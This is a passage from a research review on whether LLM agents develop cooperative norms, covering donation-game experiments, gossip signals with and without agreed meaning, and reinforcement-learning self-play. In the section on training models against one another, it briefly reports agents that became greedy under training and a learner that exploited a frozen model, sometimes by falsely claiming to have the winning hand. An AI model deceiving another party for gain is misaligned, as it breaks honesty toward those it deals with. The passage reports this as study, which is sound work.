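The models didn't work out these rules by calculating what sustains cooperation. When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards Image Scoring, even though Stern Judging would have worked much better with public labels.

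### Donations over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of whether language models would give up resources to help others. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a one-sentence strategy and played 12 rounds of a donation game. A donor could give away any part of its resources, and the recipient got double that amount. No two agents met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

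Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of agents, five times for each model. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average final resources, which rose across generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o and changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

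Claude agents succeeded in only three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. The researchers suspect a tipping point, as in the simple model of reputation. The evidence is thin, since the two failed runs would have the lowest averages by chance one time in ten.

When donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's, Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters but ended up somewhat richer, so the threat of punishment may have mattered more than actual punishment.

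The norm that the Claude agents evolved is less clear. They cooperated less when donors saw only the recipient's last donation, which suggests that the longer record helped. But one strategy from the tenth generation, which the paper prints as an example, gives more to agents who were stingy with a generous partner than to agents who were stingy with a stingy one, the opposite of Stern Judging. It donates a weighted average of the last three donations in the chain, plus 19 percentage points. When the recipient and the agent at the end of the chain have both given 30%, the strategy gives the recipient 49% if the recipient's own partner had also given 30%, but 58.5% if that partner had given 80%.

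Selection may not explain all of the improvement either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the models may tend to make these changes whenever they rewrite a strategy. If so, part of what looks like cultural evolution is the effect of a tendency from training, repeated in each generation.

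### Gossip and the meaning of a label

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, test more directly what shared language contributes. Their agents play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 in which no pair meets twice. After each encounter, the recipient can send the whole population a judgment of the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts describe a game without a fixed end and instruct agents to pursue their own long-term gain.

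The researchers also replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1. In one version they told all agents that 1 signals approval and 0 a warning. In the other they gave the signals no agreed meaning. The cooperation rates, averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, meaning given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
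| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Written gossip raised the average cooperation rate from 0.06 to 0.86. The rate reached only 0.43 when agents used signals with no agreed meaning, and 0.77 when they were told what the signals meant. Five of the eight models had rates of 0.26 or lower when they had to establish a meaning themselves. All five cooperated more once they were told the meaning. The rate for o4-mini rose from 0.20 to 0.99, but Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B still reached only 0.36 to 0.56.

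One example from o4-mini shows where the process fails. A donor refused to help because it saw no credible benefit in a good signal without an agreed meaning. The recipient then gave the donor a 0 to discourage further refusals. In the simple model, J was high because the recipient's label reflected conduct, but D stayed low because the donor didn't expect anyone to act on the label.

Both DeepSeek versions and GPT-4o Mini cooperated at least 82% of the time even when the signals had no agreed meaning. This is the study's best evidence for a new convention, but 0 and 1 are not neutral symbols. The recipient in the o4-mini example chose 0 for a refusal without being told to, as most people would. GPT-4o Mini is also a doubtful case because it helped 36% of the time without gossip, when helping could bring it no return.

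In the main experiments, the designers also helped the agents by including game-theoretic information in the prompts about when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Leaving this out made little difference for most models, but cooperation fell from 0.94 to 0.58 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.73 to 0.46 for Kimi-K2. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may rely partly on assumptions about reputation and punishment learned in pretraining.

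### Training models against one another

Any cooperative standard that models acquire in pretraining may not survive reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by reinforcement learning in self-play. In one game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they removed the game's name and called the actions A and B. At first, all the models earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but they drifted towards mutual defection as training went on.

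The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a new game in which two agents divide coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. After ordinary training, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Training had removed their habit of sharing but not their honesty, which did not lower their payoffs in this game.

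Piche and colleagues restored cooperation with Advantage Alignment, one of the methods that Song and colleagues compared with COOPER. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. The method trains each agent on

own advantage now + w × (partner's advantage now) × (own recent advantages)

where w is a positive weight. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the second term reinforces actions that benefit its partner. If it has done worse, the term reinforces actions that harm the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned 2.96 per round, close to full cooperation, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the term. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

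The researchers also ran the deviation test that COOPER lacks. They froze the trained agents and let a new learner look for the most profitable way to play Trust-and-Split against them, and it learned to cooperate. A new learner playing against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B without this training found ways to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming to have the winning hand. For example, the frozen model sometimes accepted that scissors beat rock.

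This is strong evidence that the learned behaviour makes greed unprofitable. But the designers wrote reciprocity into the learning rule, and training required access to the partner's advantages. Every game also had only two players, so no agent could judge another by how it treated a third.

### Separating new norms from inherited ones

Most of these studies used some form of meaningless label as a control. Ashery and colleagues used letters, De Marzo and colleagues used arbitrary options, and Zhu and colleagues used signals without an agreed meaning. The results with letters show that even meaningless labels can fail to be neutral. A better control would be to assign new symbols at random in each run and count how often each one comes to mean "good". If agents create the meaning themselves, the counts should be about equal.

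Researchers could test how much agents depend on the labels' usual meaning by reversing it, telling the agents that 0 signals approval and 1 signals a warning. Agents that merely apply an inherited association should make mistakes or revert to the usual meaning, while agents that reason from the stated rule should cooperate as before. Zhu and colleagues tested only the usual meaning. The closest equivalent to the reversed test is Ashery and colleagues' comparison of mirror-image histories, which their agents failed.

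Unfamiliar games such as Trust-and-Split reduce the chance that models recall how people play. Renaming the actions in a prisoner's dilemma may not be enough, because the payoffs are still recognisable. Anagnou and Salge raise this problem for a simulation based on the El Farol Bar, a well-known puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar. Shortening the name to "Bar" didn't change how the models behaved, but they may still have recognised the puzzle from its structure. NormGym avoids familiar content by using arbitrary norms, but its newcomers only had to find an existing norm rather than create one.

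Anagnou and Salge also recommend comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ashery and colleagues report that their results hold without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the bias towards certain names. But the comparison can't rule out pretraining as the cause, since both versions have been through it.

Zhu and colleagues propose letting agents learn the meaning of gossip through reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that such an experiment would have to run for a long time, because cooperation early in training may still reflect what the models learned from people. Only later would it become clear whether the game's rewards can sustain cooperation.
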